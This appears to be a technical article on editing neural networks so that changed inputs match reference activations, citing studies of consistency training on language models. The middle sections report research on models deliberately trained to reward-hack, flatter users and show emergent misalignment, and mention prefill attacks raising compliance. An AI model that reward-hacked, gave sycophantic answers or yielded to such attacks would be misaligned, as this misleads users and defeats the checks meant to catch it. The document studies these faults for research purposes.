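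*How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024) warns that when a map joining two networks is trained on outputs, it tends to create activations unlike any the network normally produces. Some layers even seemed more similar to a given layer than that layer was to itself, when similarity was judged by the joined network's performance. An edit that creates such activations might work on its training inputs for reasons that don't extend to other inputs.

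The two approaches can be combined. Csiszárik and colleagues got their most stable results when they started from the least-squares map and then trained it on outputs. A collision edit could likewise match the activations first, then make small adjustments until the edited network's scores for x' agree with the original scores for x. For language models, an engineer can also patch in the reference activations before training, as Irpan and colleagues did, to see whether a perfect match would have the intended effect.

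### The edit copies the reference input's mistakes

A perfect collision gives the changed inputs the same accuracy as the reference inputs, but it can introduce errors as well as correct them. Suppose a network correctly classifies 90 of 100 road pictures and 70 of their snowy versions, including three whose road version it gets wrong. After a perfect edit, it classifies 90 snowy pictures correctly, because the edit corrects 23 errors and introduces three.

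Mistakes in a language model's reference behaviour can be more serious. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani tested seven consistency methods on 108 models of 7 billion to 70 billion parameters that they had trained to misbehave. Only ACT matches activations. Apart from BCT, the other methods train the model on answers that it generates and then selects, scores or revises, for example by keeping the most confident of three.

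The models had four kinds of fault: reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored), emergent misalignment (broad misbehaviour that follows training on a narrow set of bad examples, such as risky financial advice), reliance on spurious correlations, and sycophancy. In the table, a negative change means the fault became less common.

| Fault | Share of runs in which it decreased, all methods | Average change with ACT, in points | Average change with BCT, in points |
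|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 63% | −55.2 | −48.5 |
| Emergent misalignment | 72% | −17.2 | −17.5 |
| Spurious correlations | 50% | +9.5 | −13.2 |
| Sycophancy | 25% | +18.8 | +10.0 |

Africa and Mani suggest that consistency training suppresses brittle behaviour and strengthens coherent behaviour. Reward hacking took many forms, such as guessing test cases and repeating questions, while sycophantic answers all followed one template of validation and praise. When two models of different sizes answered the same prompts, their answers differed about ten times as much for reward hacking as for sycophancy.

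Irpan and colleagues saw sycophancy fall because their experiments used ordinary models, which were usually not sycophantic on the reference prompts. The models that Africa and Mani trained were already sycophantic, so their reference answers were often sycophantic too, and training reproduced this behavior.

Copying can't easily explain an increase in sycophancy, though. It can raise sycophancy on the changed prompts only if the model was more sycophantic on the reference prompts. In the paper's example, the reference prompt just asks for the greatest common divisor of 56 and 21, so the model has no opinion to agree with.

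A third explanation applies only to methods that generate answers. Training models on their own unselected answers reduced reward hacking by 7.1 points and hardly changed sycophancy. Africa and Mani therefore attribute much of the improvement to the difference between the training answers and the model's usual output, and the rise in sycophancy to the way the methods select and revise answers. ACT doesn't generate answers, so this explanation can't account for its results, which included the largest changes in both directions.

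The best protection is to start from good reference behaviour. Averaged across methods, consistency training raised sycophancy by 19.8 points in the base versions of Llama 3.1, but lowered it by only 0.2 points in the versions Meta had already trained to follow instructions. Africa and Mani recommend correcting coherent faults first, then testing for misbehaviour again. For a collision edit, an engineer can check the network's output on each reference input and drop the pairs where it is wrong. This gives up part of the advantage of working without labels, but takes only one yes-or-no judgement per pair.

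### A collision removes information that another task may need

In a linear layer, an exact collision means W′(k' − k) = 0, so the layer ignores the direction k' − k in every input. If the same network also has to warn drivers about snow, and the warning depends on that direction at layer l, the edit removes evidence the warning needs, and retraining the later layers can't restore it.

The engineer can connect the warning system to an earlier layer, where snow and road still produce different activations, or keep a copy of the original weights for that task. The engineer can also edit a different layer instead, where the snow that matters has different keys from the snow that doesn't.

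Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, measured a loss of this kind in language models. Users' hints are sometimes right, so a model should ideally learn to resist wrong hints and still benefit from right ones. Gupta and colleagues trained Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B with ACT, AttCT, BCT, and the method that matches how often a behaviour occurs.

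On questions that the models got wrong without a hint, they followed both right and wrong hints more than half the time before training and much less often afterward. Depending on the method and model, the drop for right hints ranged from 2 points smaller to 7 points larger than the drop for wrong hints.

The objectives explain this result, since each loss is lowest when the model ignores the hint. About 20% of the training hints were correct, but even for those, the BCT target was the model's own answer without the hint. For Gemma, that answer differed from the correct hint in 144 of 239 cases.

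Gupta and colleagues then gave BCT targets that accounted for whether the hint was right. This mostly weakened the whole effect, so the models also resisted wrong hints less. Gupta and colleagues point to more promising work that uses reinforcement learning to reward correct answers after both right and wrong hints. That approach requires the correct answers, and a collision loss contains no information about them.

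### The difference survives elsewhere in the network

The earlier layers are frozen, so the two inputs remain distinct before layer l, and a small classifier trained on the keys can still distinguish snow from road. In a plain chain such as VGG16, an exact collision over the whole grid stops this difference from reaching the output, because every route passes through layer l. In a transformer, a skip path can carry the difference around the edited layer, and attention can later retrieve it from positions that the edit didn't match.

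In the experiments by Gupta and colleagues, every training hint came before the question. When they moved the hint to the end of the prompt, ACT and AttCT removed less than a tenth of its harmful influence. Gupta and colleagues also tested the attention heads (parallel units within an attention layer) that carry a hint to the answer. Resetting these heads to their values without the hint corrected 60% to 91% of the errors that hints still caused after training, while resetting random heads in the same layers corrected at most 12%. The heads were therefore still carrying the hint to the answer, and ACT and AttCT had mostly changed the layers before them.

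Research on fact editing provides another example, although its results apply to collision edits only by analogy. Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, call an edit superficial if the model gives the new answer to an ordinary prompt but returns to the old one when the prompt changes. For example, they edited a model to name Donald Trump as president, but it answered Joe Biden again when they put the question "Is Joe Biden the President of the U.S.?" before the same prompt.

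In one of Xie and colleagues' tests on LLaMA3, AlphaEdit made every requested edit. But when they put a Wikipedia summary of the old answer before the prompt, the model gave the old answer 72.5% of the time with AlphaEdit and 52.8% with MEMIT. A question that mentioned the old answer had less effect, bringing it back 34.5% of the time with AlphaEdit.

These rates don't measure how often old answers return in normal use, because Xie and colleagues kept only cases that met their definition of superficial editing. Every added text also concerned the old answer, so the model may have partly copied it from the prompt. They found attention heads in later layers that add the old answer back. In LLaMA3 edited with ROME, switching off the strongest of these heads lowered the old answer's probability from 57.2% to 35.6%, but raised the new answer's only from 16.5% to 20.7%.

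*One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026) offers evidence that copying can't easily explain. A mask that blocks a small set of weights, trained on a few edited facts, also recovered the original answers for other edited facts. The paper concludes that ROME and MEMIT suppress old facts without erasing them.

Xie and colleagues suggest editing the later attention layers or steering their outputs, but say that finding an effective remedy is still an open problem. For a collision edit, matching more layers and positions closes some of the routes, and testing with the misleading text in new places can reveal others. An engineer who needs a network to lose information completely, such as for privacy, should not rely on a match at one layer.

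### The loss does not determine how far the edit reaches

A collision loss depends only on the training pairs, so two edits can have the same loss but very different effects on other inputs. Suppose a layer has one output and the weights (2, 1). Snow changes a van's key by (1, 0) and a truck's key by (1, 1), so it changes the layer's output by 2 for the van and by 3 for the truck. A moving-target edit trained on the van must set the first weight to zero, but the second can take any value.

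| New weights | Loss on the van | Effect of snow on the van | Effect of snow on the truck |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 5) | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The first edit removes two thirds of the truck's difference. The second removes all of it, but only because the layer now outputs zero for every picture. The third makes the truck's problem worse. Gradient descent from the original weights finds the first solution because of the starting point and the optimiser, not the loss. The loss also does not control the drops in robustness that Brown and colleagues measured on blurred pictures.

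The meaning of the training examples also doesn't determine how far the training's effects spread. Gautam and colleagues trained Gemma 3 27B against sycophancy with MLPCT and tested it on other problems. Prefill attacks raised compliance by 52 percentage points before the training and by 34 after it, although the training included no such attacks. But the model's average distress score under repeated rejection rose from 4.50 to 5.91. They conclude that training carries over when two problems need the same correction and can backfire when they need opposite ones.

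*Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) tested models with edited facts on negated versions of the questions. If an edit had stored the meaning of a fact, the model should rarely give the new answer to a negated question. The paper concludes that most of the apparent success of current methods comes from shortcuts.

More varied pairs can make an edit work on more inputs, but they can also weaken its effect on others. When Gupta and colleagues placed BCT's training hints at four different positions, the training also worked on hints at the end of the prompt. On Llama, however, it became only half as effective for hints at the beginning. Protecting ordinary keys limits the edit's effect on inputs that should stay unchanged, as long as those keys include the cases that matter. For the snow edit, an engineer would need pairs that include trucks and slush, protected examples that include ski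 slopes, and new pictures of both kinds for the final test.
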